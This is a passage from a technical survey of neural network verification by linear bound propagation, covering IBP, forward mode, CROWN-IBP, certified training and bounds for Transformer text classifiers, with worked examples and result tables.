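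Xu and colleagues work through a network with two hidden layers on which forward mode does no better than IBP on one side. In the notation of the example network, x1 varies over [−2, 2] and x2 over [−1, 3], and

- z1 = 2·x1 + x2 and z2 = −3·x1 + 4·x2
- z3 = 4·h1 − 2·h2 and z4 = 2·h1 + h2
- y = −2·g1 + g2

Again the lower line of every unstable ReLU is zero. The three methods give these bounds on y:

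| Method | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | −56 | 32 |
| Forward | −56 | 24.29 |
| Backward | −42 | 24.29 |

The true minimum is −33, at x1 = 2 and x2 = 1.5. h1 affects y with coefficient −3.5 through g1 and +2 through g2, and the backward pass adds these to get −1.5. Forward mode has already replaced h1 by its upper line in g1 and by zero in g2, so it keeps the full −3.5. The upper line of h1 reaches 7, so losing the +2 loosens the bound by 2·7 = 14, which is the whole gap between the forward bound of −56 and the backward bound of −42.

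The upper bound has no such gap. It uses the zero line for g1, so h1 and h2 enter it only through z4, where both have positive weights and nothing cancels.

Lyu and colleagues prove that this ordering holds whenever every line stays inside the IBP rectangle, as with a = 0. Under that condition, LBP is never looser than IBP, and CROWN is never looser than LBP. LBP can still tie with IBP, as it does here.

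### Symbolic intervals and zonotopes

Two verifiers from 2018 also carry linear functions forward from the input. Neurify keeps a lower and an upper linear equation for each neuron, together called a symbolic interval. It bounds an unstable ReLU with two parallel lines, s·z below and s·z + t above, as Fast-Lin does. On the example network, each first-layer ReLU output lies between 0.5·z and 0.5·z + 1, and the same recursion gives y ≤ 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 3, which is again at most 4. Although these lines differ from those used above, h2 causes the same problem.

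DeepZ, an earlier system from the group behind DeepPoly, uses zonotopes to avoid this. A zonotope describes each neuron by one linear function rather than two, with extra variables, called error terms, that range over [−1, 1]. For an unstable ReLU between the same parallel lines, DeepZ writes

h = s·z + t/2 + (t/2)·e

where e is a new error term that belongs to this neuron alone. Every later neuron that depends on h contains the same e. On the example network, the first two layers give

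z3 = x1 + 0.5·e1 + 0.5·e2

z4 = x2 + 0.5·e1 − 0.5·e2

Both lie in [−2, 2], so the second layer's ReLUs have the same lines and add e3 and e4. The output is

y = 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 0.5·e1 + 0.5·e3 + 0.5·e4 + 1

which is at most 3.5. The term e2 has dropped out, because it entered z3 and z4 with opposite signs. With the same lines, symbolic intervals gave 4.

In general, the coefficient of a neuron's error term in the output is t/2 times the neuron's effect on the output, summed over all paths. A backward pass with parallel lines computes the same sum, so the two methods give the same result when they use the same hidden-layer bounds. A forward sweep with shared error terms therefore recovers the tightness that symbolic intervals lose.

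The drawback is that the coefficient matrix gains one column for every unstable neuron. If all neurons in the ten-layer network are unstable, the matrix for the ninth hidden layer has 9,000 columns instead of 1,000. The newest error terms need almost no computation, since each belongs to one neuron, but all older columns need a full matrix product at every layer. With all neurons unstable, the hidden layers need 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 large products, the same number as full backward mode. If only one neuron in ten is unstable, they need about 11, close to the 8 of plain forward mode.

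Zonotopes thus save time mainly on networks with few unstable neurons. Lyu and colleagues found that more than 95% of the neurons in a normally trained network were unstable. DeepZ also cannot use CROWN's adaptive lower line, because a single error term can describe only a band between parallel lines. The dynamic-forward method in auto_LiRPA resembles a zonotope in that it may add new input variables at nonlinear operations.

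### LBP against IBP

Lyu and colleagues proposed LBP in 2021 to verify networks too large for CROWN. On the normally trained MNIST classifier, LBP took 0.027 seconds per image, compared with 0.006 for IBP and 0.25 for CROWN. With 784 inputs, LBP needs about 784 times as many operations as IBP, yet it took only 4.5 times as long. The GPU probably accounts for most of the difference, since it can process the columns of the coefficient matrix in parallel.

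The gain in tightness depended on how the network was trained. On a normally trained CIFAR-10 network, LBP's output intervals were one to three orders of magnitude narrower than IBP's over a wide range of ε, according to the supplementary materials. On a network trained to have good IBP bounds, the verified errors at ε = 8/255 were nearly equal:

| Lower lines | IBP | LBP |
|---|---|---|
| inside the IBP rectangle | 70.10% | 70.05% |
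| CROWN's adaptive rule | 70.10% | 100% |

LBP could not prove any image robust with the adaptive rule, and CROWN has related difficulties on networks of this kind. With the other lines, LBP improved on IBP by 0.05 percentage points.

Lyu and colleagues attribute the small gain to training with IBP, which leaves most neurons with u ≤ 0. These neurons always return zero, so IBP and LBP describe them identically. To test this explanation, they replaced every ReLU in the trained network with a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small slope instead of setting them to zero, without changing the weights. LBP's advantage grew with the slope, and at a slope of 0.01 its bounds were already much tighter than IBP's. This supports their explanation and also means that plain forward mode was of little use for the robustly trained image classifiers that set the records for verified error.

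### Networks with few inputs

Forward mode takes fewer operations on small control networks because their inputs are only a few measurements, but recent work on such networks mostly uses CROWN.

Sosnin and Tsay (2024), in *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening*, studied controllers with four inputs and two outputs. They needed hidden-layer bounds for an exact solver and computed them with auto_LiRPA, which offers forward mode, but they chose IBP and CROWN. On networks with six layers of ten neurons, the average results were:

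| Method | Time | Width of the output bounds |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.04 s | 130.29 |
| CROWN | 0.02 s | 51.64 |
| Exact solver for every neuron | 5.47 s | 22.78 |

CROWN was no slower than IBP. On a network of this size, full backward propagation takes only about 13,000 multiplications per side, which a modern processor finishes in microseconds, so nearly all of the measured time must be overhead. Forward propagation would reduce the count to about 2,000, but users wouldn't notice the time saved, and the bounds would be looser.

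Forward mode would offer more when the computation is deep. Sosnin and Tsay also bounded where the controlled system could be after four time steps, which amounts to chaining four copies of the controller into one deep network that still has only four inputs. CROWN's time rose to 1.35 seconds, while IBP took 0.03. But tightness mattered more in this setting. The relaxation gap, which is how far the solver's first, approximate answer lies from the exact one, averaged about 460,000% with CROWN's bounds and 2,200,000% with IBP's. A method looser than CROWN would start the solver from a worse position.

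*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) avoids forward mode for neural networks because of its looseness. The method predicts which states a robot or vehicle can reach, using linear Taylor models, each a linear function of the input plus an interval for the remaining error. It propagates these models forward through the known equations of motion, but switches to CROWN for the neural networks because forward propagation relaxes each nonlinear layer independently and the errors accumulate. To convert CROWN's result back into a Taylor model, it forces the upper and lower bounds to share the same slope. This restricts CROWN's choice of lines but keeps the cancellation of the backward pass.

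The same preference appears in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial for control engineers. Its solver tightens bounds by repeatedly splitting the problem into cases, and when limited to one iteration it returns the plain CROWN bound. It can also return the coefficients of that bound as a linear approximation of the system's behaviour. Forward mode produces such coefficients for every layer as a by-product, but only the output layer's coefficients matter for a controller's next state.

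## Interval bounds for hidden layers and a backward pass for the output (CROWN-IBP)

CROWN-IBP computes its hidden-layer bounds with interval arithmetic and runs a backward pass only for the output. Zhang and colleagues proposed it in 2019 for training provably robust networks. Such training computes bounds millions of times, so speed matters more than it does in a single proof.

### A bound at every training step

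Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the network scores the wrong classes too highly. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss, which depends only on the margins m_i between the correct class and each other class i:

L(m) = log(1 + the sum of exp(−m_i) over all other classes)

The loss falls when any margin grows. A robust network needs a low loss at every input in the perturbation set, so we would like to minimise the largest loss over that set. Finding this maximum exactly is as hard as exact verification, so training has to replace it with something easier to compute.

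Adversarial training replaces the maximum loss over the perturbation set with the loss at one bad input. It usually finds that input by projected gradient descent (PGD), which moves the input in small steps that raise the loss and returns it to the perturbation set whenever it leaves. PGD may miss the worst input, so the loss it finds is only a lower bound on the maximum.

Certified training instead minimizes L(m_low), an upper bound on the worst-case loss, where m_low contains proven lower bounds on the margins. Eric Wong and Zico Kolter showed in 2018 that, for cross-entropy, L(m_low) is at least as large as the loss at any input in the perturbation set.

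Each training step changes the weights, so the computer has to recompute an image's bounds each time it uses that image. It also has to differentiate the bounds with respect to the weights, which means keeping intermediate results in memory. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues trained on the 50,000 images for 3,200 epochs and used linear bounds in 1,600 of them, which comes to 80 million bound computations. CROWN took half an hour per image on a large CIFAR-10 network, and at that speed one processor would need more than 4,000 years to do them all.

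### The convex outer polytope and random projections

Wong and Kolter had already trained networks on linear bounds. They enclose the irregular region of outputs that a network can produce over a perturbation set in a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and no dents. To do this, they let each unstable ReLU take any value between max(0, z) and the upper line, where z is its input. Finding the lowest margin over the polytope is a linear program. Instead of solving it, they use one backward pass to find a good feasible solution to its dual, a companion problem in which every feasible solution gives a valid lower bound on the margin. On ReLU networks, the result equals that of Fast-Lin, which bounds each ReLU between two parallel lines.

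The hidden layers need the same passes as in CROWN, and the work again grows with the square of the depth. Wong, Kolter and two co-authors reduced this work with random Cauchy projections. To concretize a neuron's linear function over a box, we need only the sum |c1| + |c2| + … of its coefficients' absolute values. The Cauchy distribution is bell-shaped with very heavy tails. If R1, R2, … are independent standard Cauchy numbers, then c1·R1 + c2·R2 + … has the same distribution as a single standard Cauchy number multiplied by |c1| + |c2| + …. The median absolute value of a standard Cauchy number is 1, so we can estimate |c1| + |c2| + … by drawing 50 such random sums and taking the median of their absolute values.

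This saves work because we never form the coefficients. With parallel lines, each neuron has one slope whatever the sign of its coefficient, so the coefficient matrix is a product of weight matrices and slopes. We can multiply this product by a random matrix with 50 columns, starting at the input end, so that every intermediate matrix has only 50 columns. The constants in the upper lines require a similar sum for each earlier hidden layer, so the number of products still grows with the square of the depth, but each product is much smaller.

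The median may be too low, which makes the hidden-layer bounds too narrow to guarantee anything. This is acceptable during training because the estimate only guides the weights, and an exact bound can be computed at the end.

On a small four-layer MNIST network, the polytope method with 50 projections was still 8 times slower than CROWN-IBP, which used none, and took 4 times the memory. Zhang and colleagues also tracked the size of the second layer's weights while raising ε from 0 to 0.3 over 60 epochs. The weights kept growing under CROWN-IBP, but under polytope training they did not grow, and from about ε = 0.2 they began to shrink while the verified error climbed. They conjecture that training on tight linear bounds over-regularises the network, because the easiest way to tighten such a bound is to make the weights smaller, which leaves the network less able to tell the classes apart.

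### One interval pass, then one backward pass

CROWN-IBP computes its bound in two passes, without a separate backward pass for any hidden layer. An IBP pass from the input to the output gives the bounds l and u for every hidden neuron, and these determine the lines that bound each ReLU. One backward pass then runs from the margins to the input, as the output pass in CROWN does.

The IBP pass costs about 2r and the backward pass about D_y·r. In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, with n neurons per layer and n_L outputs, the backward pass takes O(L·n²·n_L) time, which is linear in depth. On the network with ten weight layers of width 1,000 the counts are:

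| Method | Multiplications |
|---|---|
| IBP | 1.8×10^7 |
| CROWN-IBP | 1.1×10^8 |
| Forward mode | 8×10^9 |
| Full backward | 3.6×10^10 |

CROWN-IBP also speeds up the backward pass through convolutional layers, which apply one small set of weights, the kernel, at every position in an image. GPUs have no efficient operation for multiplying two convolutions with slopes in between, so a backward pass that starts at a hidden convolutional layer has to write out at least one of the kernels as a large or sparse matrix. CROWN-IBP starts at the small, fully connected last layer, so its coefficient matrix can go back through each convolution by transposed convolution, which GPUs already perform quickly because ordinary backpropagation uses it.

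Measured times differ less than the counts. On the normally trained MNIST classifier that Lyu and colleagues timed, CROWN-IBP took 0.011 seconds per image, about twice as long as IBP and less than half as long as LBP (forward mode). Training times on a single GPU, in seconds, were as follows:

| Network | IBP | CROWN-IBP | Polytope, 50 projections |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 weight layers, narrow | 245 | 371 | 1,708 |
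| MNIST, 5 weight layers, wide | 1,032 | 3,649 | 160,794 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 weight layers | 1,407 | 4,137 | 51,145 |

Training the wide MNIST network took almost two days with the polytope method and one hour with CROWN-IBP. CROWN-IBP took 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as IBP, although with ten classes we might expect a factor of up to ten. Zhang and colleagues explain that the factor is smaller because CROWN-IBP computes the backward pass only during part of training and makes better use of the GPU.

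### The example network

In the example network, IBP gave the exact bounds [−2, 2] for z1, z2 and z4, and [−1, 3] for z3. The upper lines for h1, h2 and g2 are therefore still 0.5·z + 1, but the upper line for g1 is now steeper, at 0.75(z3 + 1).

| After | Upper bound on y |
|---|---|
| the output weights | g1 + g2 |
| the second layer's ReLUs | (3/4)·z3 + (1/2)·z4 + 7/4 |
| the second layer's weights | (5/4)·h1 + (1/4)·h2 + 1 |
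| the first layer's ReLUs | (5/8)·z1 + (1/8)·z2 + 5/2 |
| the first layer's weights | (3/4)·x1 + (1/2)·x2 + 5/2 |
| concretization | 3/4 + 1/2 + 5/2 = 3.75 |

CROWN-IBP proves y ≤ 3.75. Full backward proved 3.5, and the entire difference comes from the interval for z3. To see this, let u be the upper limit on z3, so that the upper line of g1 has slope s = u/(u + 1). The same backward pass with s left as a symbol gives

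y ≤ 3s + 1.5

IBP gives u = 3, so the slope is 3/4 and the upper bound on y is 3.75. Full backward propagation gives u = 2, which lowers the slope to 2/3 and the bound to 3.5. With the true limit u = 1, the slope would be 1/2 and the bound would be 3, the true maximum of y.

Forward mode gave a looser bound, 4, on this network even though its interval for z3, [−1, 2], was tighter. The backward pass of CROWN-IBP adds the two coefficients of h2 before it chooses a line, which helps more here than a tighter interval. But CROWN-IBP is not always tighter than forward mode. Lyu and colleagues prove that both methods lie between IBP and full CROWN in tightness when every line stays inside the IBP rectangle, but they do not rank the two.

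### A loss that changes its bound as training proceeds

Training on IBP bounds alone had already worked well in 2018, but it was unstable. At the start the network has ordinary weights, the intervals are extremely wide, and the loss computed from them gives the optimizer little to work with. CROWN-IBP training uses the tighter bound to get through this phase. Zhang and colleagues minimise

κ·L(m) + (1 − κ)·L((1 − β)·m_IBP + β·m_CI)

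where m contains the margins on the unaltered image, and m_IBP and m_CI are the lower bounds on the margins from IBP and CROWN-IBP. Any weighted average of two valid lower bounds is itself a valid lower bound, so the second term remains an upper bound on the worst loss for every β between 0 and 1. The weight κ sets how much the network should care about ordinary accuracy.

Training starts with ordinary epochs that use no bounds. Then ε rises slowly from zero to its full value while β falls from 1 to 0 and κ moves from its starting value to its final value, for instance from 1 to 0.5. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary phase lasted 320 epochs and the rise in ε lasted 1,600. For the remaining 1,280 epochs β was 0, so the network trained on IBP alone at full ε.

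By then IBP is no longer a loose bound for this network. Zhang and colleagues plotted the gap between the two bounds, which was large when ε began to rise and nearly zero by the end, because the optimizer finds weights for which the intervals are narrow. Starting with the tighter bound also made the outcome more reliable. Among eight medium-sized CIFAR-10 networks trained at ε = 8/255 with κ going from 1 to 0.5, the worst one had a verified error of 97.93% after IBP training and 76.66% after CROWN-IBP training.

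On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, they kept β at 1 throughout training. Linear bounds constrain the weights, and some constraint is useful when ε is small. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, one network trained with CROWN-IBP clearly overfit, with a verified error of 0.01% on its training images and 5.63% on new ones. A small L1 penalty on the weights reduced the verified error on new images to 3.60%.

### Results in 2019

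The table gives verified errors, with the error on unaltered test images in brackets. The IBP column is for networks of the same architecture that Zhang and colleagues trained themselves, and the last column gives the best results published at the time for the polytope method with random projections.

| Test | CROWN-IBP | IBP | Polytope |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 7.02% (1.82%) | 8.47% (2.12%) | 43.1% (14.87%) |
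| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 46.03% (28.48%) | 55.19% (39.22%) | 46.11% (31.72%) |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 66.94% (54.02%) | 70.81% (58.43%) | 78.22% (71.33%) |

The best published IBP figure for MNIST at 0.3 was slightly lower, at 8.21%. At 2/255, CROWN-IBP was the first IBP-based method to beat the polytope result, though its verified error was only slightly lower.

PGD attacks on the same networks succeeded almost as often as the proofs failed. At 8/255, the network misclassified 65.42% of test images under attack and had a verified error of 66.94%, so a perfect verifier could have certified at most another 1.5% of the images. After this kind of training, loose bounds account for very little of the verified error. Most of it comes from actual misclassifications, over half of which occur on unaltered images.

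### Loss fusion

CROWN-IBP's backward pass carries one row per class, which is acceptable for ten classes but not for the 200 in Tiny ImageNet or the 1,000 in ImageNet. In 2020, Xu and colleagues removed this dependence on the number of classes with loss fusion, which treats the loss itself as the network's output. The loss is a single number, so D_y becomes 1.

Write S for the expression inside the logarithm, so that L = log S and

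S = 1 + the sum of exp(−m_i) over all other classes

An upper bound on S gives an upper bound on L, because the logarithm is increasing. The function exp(−m) is convex, so the straight line between its two endpoints lies above it, as with the upper line of a ReLU. We need lower and upper bounds on each margin to construct this line, and IBP supplies them. Adding the lines for all classes gives one linear function of the margins. The backward pass therefore starts from a single row, and the whole bound takes O(r) time, like IBP.

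Fusion can also tighten the bound. Suppose a classifier has two wrong classes with margins x and −x, where x varies over [−1, 1]. Bounding each margin separately gives both a lower limit of −1, so S ≤ 1 + e + e ≈ 6.44 and the loss is at most 1.86. But the two margins cannot both be −1 at the same x. On [−1, 1], exp(−m) is bounded above by its chord, which is about 1.54 − 1.18·m, and the x terms cancel when we add the chords for the two classes. This gives S ≤ 4.09 and a loss of at most 1.41, which is the exact maximum.

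Xu and colleagues prove that the fused bound is never worse than the separate one, given the same bounds on the margins. In a fused pass the margin bounds come from IBP, so the guarantee only covers comparison with a separate bound that uses IBP's margins. The fused bound may be looser than that of an unfused CROWN-IBP pass, which computes tighter lower bounds on the margins before applying the exponential.

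They measured time per epoch and total memory on four GPUs:

| Dataset and network | Ordinary training | IBP | IBP+backward, no fusion | IBP+backward, fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CNN-7 | 11.89 s, 4.4 GB | 22.23 s, 7.1 GB | 56.05 s, 20.5 GB | 33.40 s, 10.3 GB |
| CIFAR-10, ResNeXt | 14.78 s, 4.7 GB | 32.44 s, 11.3 GB | 132.70 s, 43.7 GB | 55.84 s, 18.6 GB |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 19.39 s, 7.2 GB | 43.65 s, 13.5 GB | out of memory | 74.78 s, 22.0 GB |
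| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 22.07 s, 6.6 GB | 54.40 s, 16.8 GB | out of memory | 90.79 s, 27.5 GB |
| Tiny ImageNet, CNN-7 | 56.70 s, 4.2 GB | 112.09 s, 7.1 GB | out of memory | 163.29 s, 10.6 GB |
| Tiny ImageNet, WideResNet | 133.11 s, 10.9 GB | 407.74 s, 24.1 GB | out of memory | 635.50 s, 39.1 GB |

For CNN-7, a plain convolutional network with seven layers, the training times with fusion were close to what the simple count predicts. IBP should take 2 times as long as ordinary training, and it took 1.9 times as long. Adding one backward row raises the expected factor to 3, and the measured factors were 2.8 on CIFAR-10 and 2.9 on Tiny ImageNet. For the other networks, the factors were higher, at 3.7 to 4.8. Without fusion, ResNeXt barely fit in the four GPUs' combined 44 GB of memory, and none of the networks fit when trained on Tiny ImageNet.

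Every network that Xu and colleagues trained this way had a lower verified error than its IBP-trained counterpart, by two to three percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and by about one point on Tiny ImageNet at 1/255. Their best CIFAR-10 result, 66.62%, was only slightly better than the 66.94% reported in 2019. They could also train on ImageNet, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, where the verified error at 1/255 was 91.27%.

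### When the tighter method gives the looser bound

Once a network has gone through IBP training, it seems natural to verify it with CROWN, which is usually much tighter. Zhang and colleagues tried this on small four-layer networks and found the opposite of what they expected:

| IBP-trained network | Verified by IBP | Verified by CROWN | Verified by the polytope method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 5.83% | 7.05% | 8.90% |
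| MNIST, ε = 0.2 | 7.37% | 24.17% | 45.37% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 10.68% | 65.26% | 97.77% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 73.34% | 82.68% | 91.44% |

Each row describes one network, so the true robustness is the same in every column. At ε = 0.3, IBP proves about 89% of the images robust, while CROWN proves only 35%.

Lyu and colleagues trace this to the lower line of the unstable ReLUs. They prove that IBP is a special case of CROWN in which both lines are flat, the lower at 0 and the upper at u. CROWN's upper line never rises above u on the interval, but under the adaptive rule its lower line can drop below 0.

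The example network has the same defect when we use the adaptive rule to bound y from below. The interval [−1, 3] for z3 gives g1 the lower line z3. The other three intervals are symmetric around zero, so their lower lines stay at 0. The backward pass then gives y ≥ z3 = h1 + h2 − 1 ≥ −1. IBP gives the exact bound y ≥ 0, and so does the backward pass with a = 0. Full backward propagation would not improve on −1, because its interval [−1, 2] for z3 leads to the same lower line.

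The adaptive rule usually gives tighter bounds on normally trained networks. IBP training, however, optimizes the weights to give good results with flat lines. For IBP-trained networks, Lyu and colleagues therefore recommend what they call the tight strategy, which sets a = 0 for every unstable neuron. They prove that with these lines CROWN is at least as tight as CROWN-IBP, which is at least as tight as IBP.

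They tested this on 100 images with the IBP-trained CIFAR-10 network from the LBP comparison, where IBP's verified error was 70.10% and its average lower bound on the margins 2.125:

| Lower line in CROWN-IBP | Verified error | Average lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| adaptive | 85.66% | −12.016 |
| tight | 70.01% | 2.152 |

The experiment does not repeat the most dramatic case, MNIST at 0.3, because full CROWN needed too much memory for this network. The theorem still applies, so with a = 0, CROWN's verified error on that network could not exceed IBP's 10.68%.

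With the right line, CROWN-IBP improves on IBP by only 0.09 percentage points because IBP training leaves most ReLUs permanently at zero, which also limited LBP. Lyu and colleagues argue that these dead neurons also harm the network because they pass no gradient and can represent nothing. They replaced the ReLU with ParamRamp, which also becomes flat above a threshold learned for each neuron. A neuron can then be insensitive to perturbations without being stuck at zero. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, this lowered the verified error after CROWN-IBP training from 66.94% to 65.19%, a better result than Xu and colleagues got with larger ReLU networks.

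### Certified training in 2026

Researchers have since moved the linear bounds out of the training loop. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) report in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* that training on tighter relaxations consistently does worse than training on IBP. Zhang and colleagues had suspected that IBP is easier to optimise, since an IBP pass amounts to an ordinary ReLU network with two images as its input. According to Melis and colleagues, later researchers pointed to discontinuities that tight relaxations introduce into the loss, and found that IBP training, unlike other methods, makes the network's bounds propagate more tightly.

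The leading methods now mix IBP with adversarial training. One of them, CC-IBP, computes the loss from the averaged margins

(1 − α)·m_adv + α·m_IBP

where m_adv contains the margins at an input found by an attack. The formula resembles the blend of 2019, but m_adv is not a lower bound, so the loss no longer bounds the worst case and a low value proves nothing. The proof comes after training, from a verifier that combines linear relaxations with branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases. Because the verifier is stronger than IBP, the network does not have to be so simple that intervals alone can certify it, and it keeps more of its ordinary accuracy.

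Even so, De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, calls the ordinary accuracy of these networks "still far from ideal". He trains the certified network to imitate the internal features of a teacher, an adversarially trained network that is accurate but hard to verify. Melis and colleagues imitate the teacher's class probabilities instead and leave the IBP term unchanged. In a common set-up, this gave up to 5.40 percentage points more certified accuracy than imitating features. Each training step takes about as much computation as IBP and PGD together, plus one evaluation of the teacher.

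## Forward bounds for hidden layers and a backward pass for the output: text classifiers

CROWN-IBP computes its hidden-layer bounds with interval arithmetic, which ignores that neurons share inputs. Forward+backward computes them with forward-mode linear bound propagation instead. One forward pass gives the lower and upper bounds l and u for every hidden neuron, and one backward pass then bounds the output. Xu and colleagues suggest this method when tighter hidden-layer bounds are worth the extra time.

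On the network with ten weight layers of width 1,000, the backward pass adds about 1% to the work of the forward sweep. On ACAS Xu it roughly doubles the work, but the two steps together still use about one eleventh as many multiplications as full backward propagation. The method therefore suits networks in which few inputs vary, such as a text classifier when an attacker can change only a word or two.

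### The example network with a third ReLU layer

On the example network, forward mode gave z3 and z4 the same bounds as full backward, [−1, 2] and [−2, 2]. The ReLUs therefore get the same bounding lines, and the backward pass from y is the same calculation. Forward+backward also proves y ≤ 3.5.

Forward+backward and full backward give the same bounds on every network with two ReLU layers if they choose lines by the same rule, because forward mode loses no tightness across a single ReLU layer. Their bounds can first differ at the third layer, where forward mode has already fixed one line for h2 in z3 and another in z4. The bounds on that layer affect the output only if a ReLU follows it, so the output bounds can differ only in networks with at least three ReLU layers.

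We can extend the example by letting z5 = g1 + g2 − 2 and making w = max(0, z5) the new output. The true maximum of w is 1.

| Method | Upper limit on z5 | Upper bound on w |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 3 | 3 |
| IBP+backward | 3 | 2.25 |
| Forward | 2 | 2 |
| Forward+backward | 2 | 1.75 |
| Full backward | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The lower limit on z5 is −2 in every row. With forward mode's upper limit of 2, the line 0.5(z5 + 2), which equals 0.5(g1 + g2), bounds the new ReLU from above. The backward pass bounds g1 + g2 by 3.5 as before, so w is at most 1.75. With full backward's upper limit of 1.5, the line has a flatter slope of 3/7, so w is at most 1.5.

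### Products of two perturbed quantities

A Transformer text classifier first turns each word into a list of numbers, its embedding, and then mixes information between words through attention. For each position i, affine layers compute a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i. The score of position j for position i is the dot product of q_i and k_j. A softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The output at position i is the sum of the values v_j, each multiplied by its weight.

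When the words vary, both factors of these products can vary, and no line in one variable can enclose such a product. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, the first verification method for this architecture, enclose it between two planes. If x lies in [l_x, u_x] and y in [l_y, u_y], then

l_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·l_y ≤ x·y ≤ u_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·u_y

The lower plane is valid because (x − l_x)(y − l_y) cannot be negative, and the upper plane is valid because (x − l_x)(u_y − y) cannot be negative. Shi and colleagues prove that these planes minimize the volume between themselves and the product. An earlier method for recurrent networks used gradient descent to find its planes, which is too slow for an operation that attention repeats so often.

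The smallest volume does not guarantee the best bound. If x and y both range over [−1, 1], the lower plane is −x − y − 1. At x = y = 1 it gives −3, while interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −1 for the product. CROWN's adaptive lower line for the ReLU has the same weakness. Even if every ReLU has a flat lower line, the product's lower plane can make forward mode looser than IBP.

Division has no similar closed form, because the error of a candidate plane can be largest in the middle of the region as well as at its corners. Shi and colleagues therefore relax 1/y first and then multiply by x. The reciprocal is finite only if the lower bound on the sum of exponentials stays above zero, which limits the choice of tangent line under each exponential. They prefer the tangent at the midpoint of the interval, but on [0, 4] the tangent at 2 falls to about −7.4 at the left end, where the exponential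 is 1. In such cases they move the point of contact to just below l + 1, where l is the left end of the interval. Here that point is 0.99, which keeps the tangent barely positive.

Layer normalization caused a similar problem because the standard version divides the numbers at each position by their standard deviation. If a number may lie on either side of the mean, the linear lower bound on its squared deviation is zero, so the lower bound on the divisor can become tiny and the bound on the result huge. Shi and colleagues removed the division from their networks. For a one-layer Transformer trained on Yelp reviews, this lowered accuracy from 91.7% to 91.5% and raised the certified radius from about 0.1% to 48% of the distance to the nearest word that changes the label.

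### Many hidden values and few perturbed words

Attention also creates many values that need bounds. The main experiments of Shi and colleagues used 256 numbers per word and four attention heads, which are separate attention computations that run in parallel. With 32 words, one attention layer has 8,192 numbers each for the queries, the keys and the values, and 4·32² = 4,096 scores. The exponentials, their sums, the reciprocals and the weights bring the total to about 37,000, and full backward needs a row for each of them.

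The rows also become long once a backward pass crosses an earlier attention layer. Every output of attention depends on every word, so each row then has coefficients for all 32 positions, and the matrix for the 4,096 scores has 8,192 columns and 34 million entries. In forward mode, the columns correspond only to the perturbed inputs. If one word varies and its embedding also has 256 numbers, the matrix has 256 columns and one million entries.

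Shi and colleagues count the matrices each method needs for a Transformer with m sub-layers and n positions. Full backward propagation needs on the order of m²n², one for each pair of sub-layers and pair of positions. Forward propagation needs on the order of mn, and its matrices are of comparable size as long as few words vary.

Unlike forward+backward, their own method propagates bounds forward only inside attention, from the queries, keys and values to the output, and stores the result as linear functions of the perturbed words. For every other sub-layer, it runs a backward pass to the nearest earlier attention layer and inserts the stored functions there. Positions do not interact between attention layers, so each position needs only its own matrices and the count falls to m²n.

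They compared the three methods on small Transformers whose hidden layers had a quarter of the usual width, and perturbed one word. The table gives the average certified radius, which is the largest Euclidean distance within which the method can prove that moving the word's embedding won't change the label. SST is a collection of film reviews.

| Method | Yelp: radius | Yelp: time | SST: radius | SST: time |
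|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 0.599 | 12.4 s | 0.366 | 12.6 s |
| Combined | 0.946 | 26.0 s | 0.439 | 24.3 s |
| Full backward | 0.947 | 140.4 s | 0.439 | 178.8 s |

The combined method took about twice as long as forward mode, but it was 5 to 7 times faster than full backward mode and certified almost as large a radius. Forward mode certified 63% of full backward mode's radius on Yelp and 83% on SST. Results were similar for two other distance measures.

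Shi and colleagues attribute forward mode's looseness to how it handles the signs of the weights. Each affine step in forward mode multiplies the difference between the upper and lower coefficient matrices by |W|, the absolute values of the weights, so the differences can only add up. A backward step multiplies the corresponding difference by W itself, so positive and negative terms can cancel. The combined method keeps this cancellation in the feed-forward parts of the network. It also loses little tightness inside the first attention layer. Without the division in layer normalization, the queries, keys and values there are exact linear functions of the embeddings, so the bounds on the scores are the same in either direction.

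Bounds were still loose on deeper networks. These are average radii on Yelp at the full width, for ten test sentences of at most 32 words:

| Transformer layers | IBP | Combined | Nearest word that changes the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1×10^−4 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 2.2×10^−7 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 7.1×10^−10 | 0.072 | 1.090 |

The last column gives an upper limit on the true radius, found by trying every word in the vocabulary. The true radius may be smaller, since a point that corresponds to no word might change the label at a shorter distance. Some of the gap between this limit and the certified radius may therefore be real fragility, but the limit hardly changes with depth while the certified radius falls to less than a sixth of its initial value. The radius certified by IBP shrinks by a factor of several hundred or more with each added layer. In 2020, Shi and colleagues considered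 large pre-trained models such as BERT too hard to verify tightly.

### Synonym substitution on SST-2

Xu and colleagues tested forward+backward on word substitutions rather than perturbations bounded by distance. They trained sentiment classifiers on SST-2, the two-class version of SST, and allowed up to six words to change. The candidates for each word were its eight nearest neighbours in an embedding space built to keep synonyms close and antonyms apart. A language model then discarded candidates that made the sentence much less likely.

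The limit on the number of changes enters only at the last step, when the method turns the linear bound into a number. The bound is a sum with one term per word:

bound = constant + c_1·e_1 + c_2·e_2 + …

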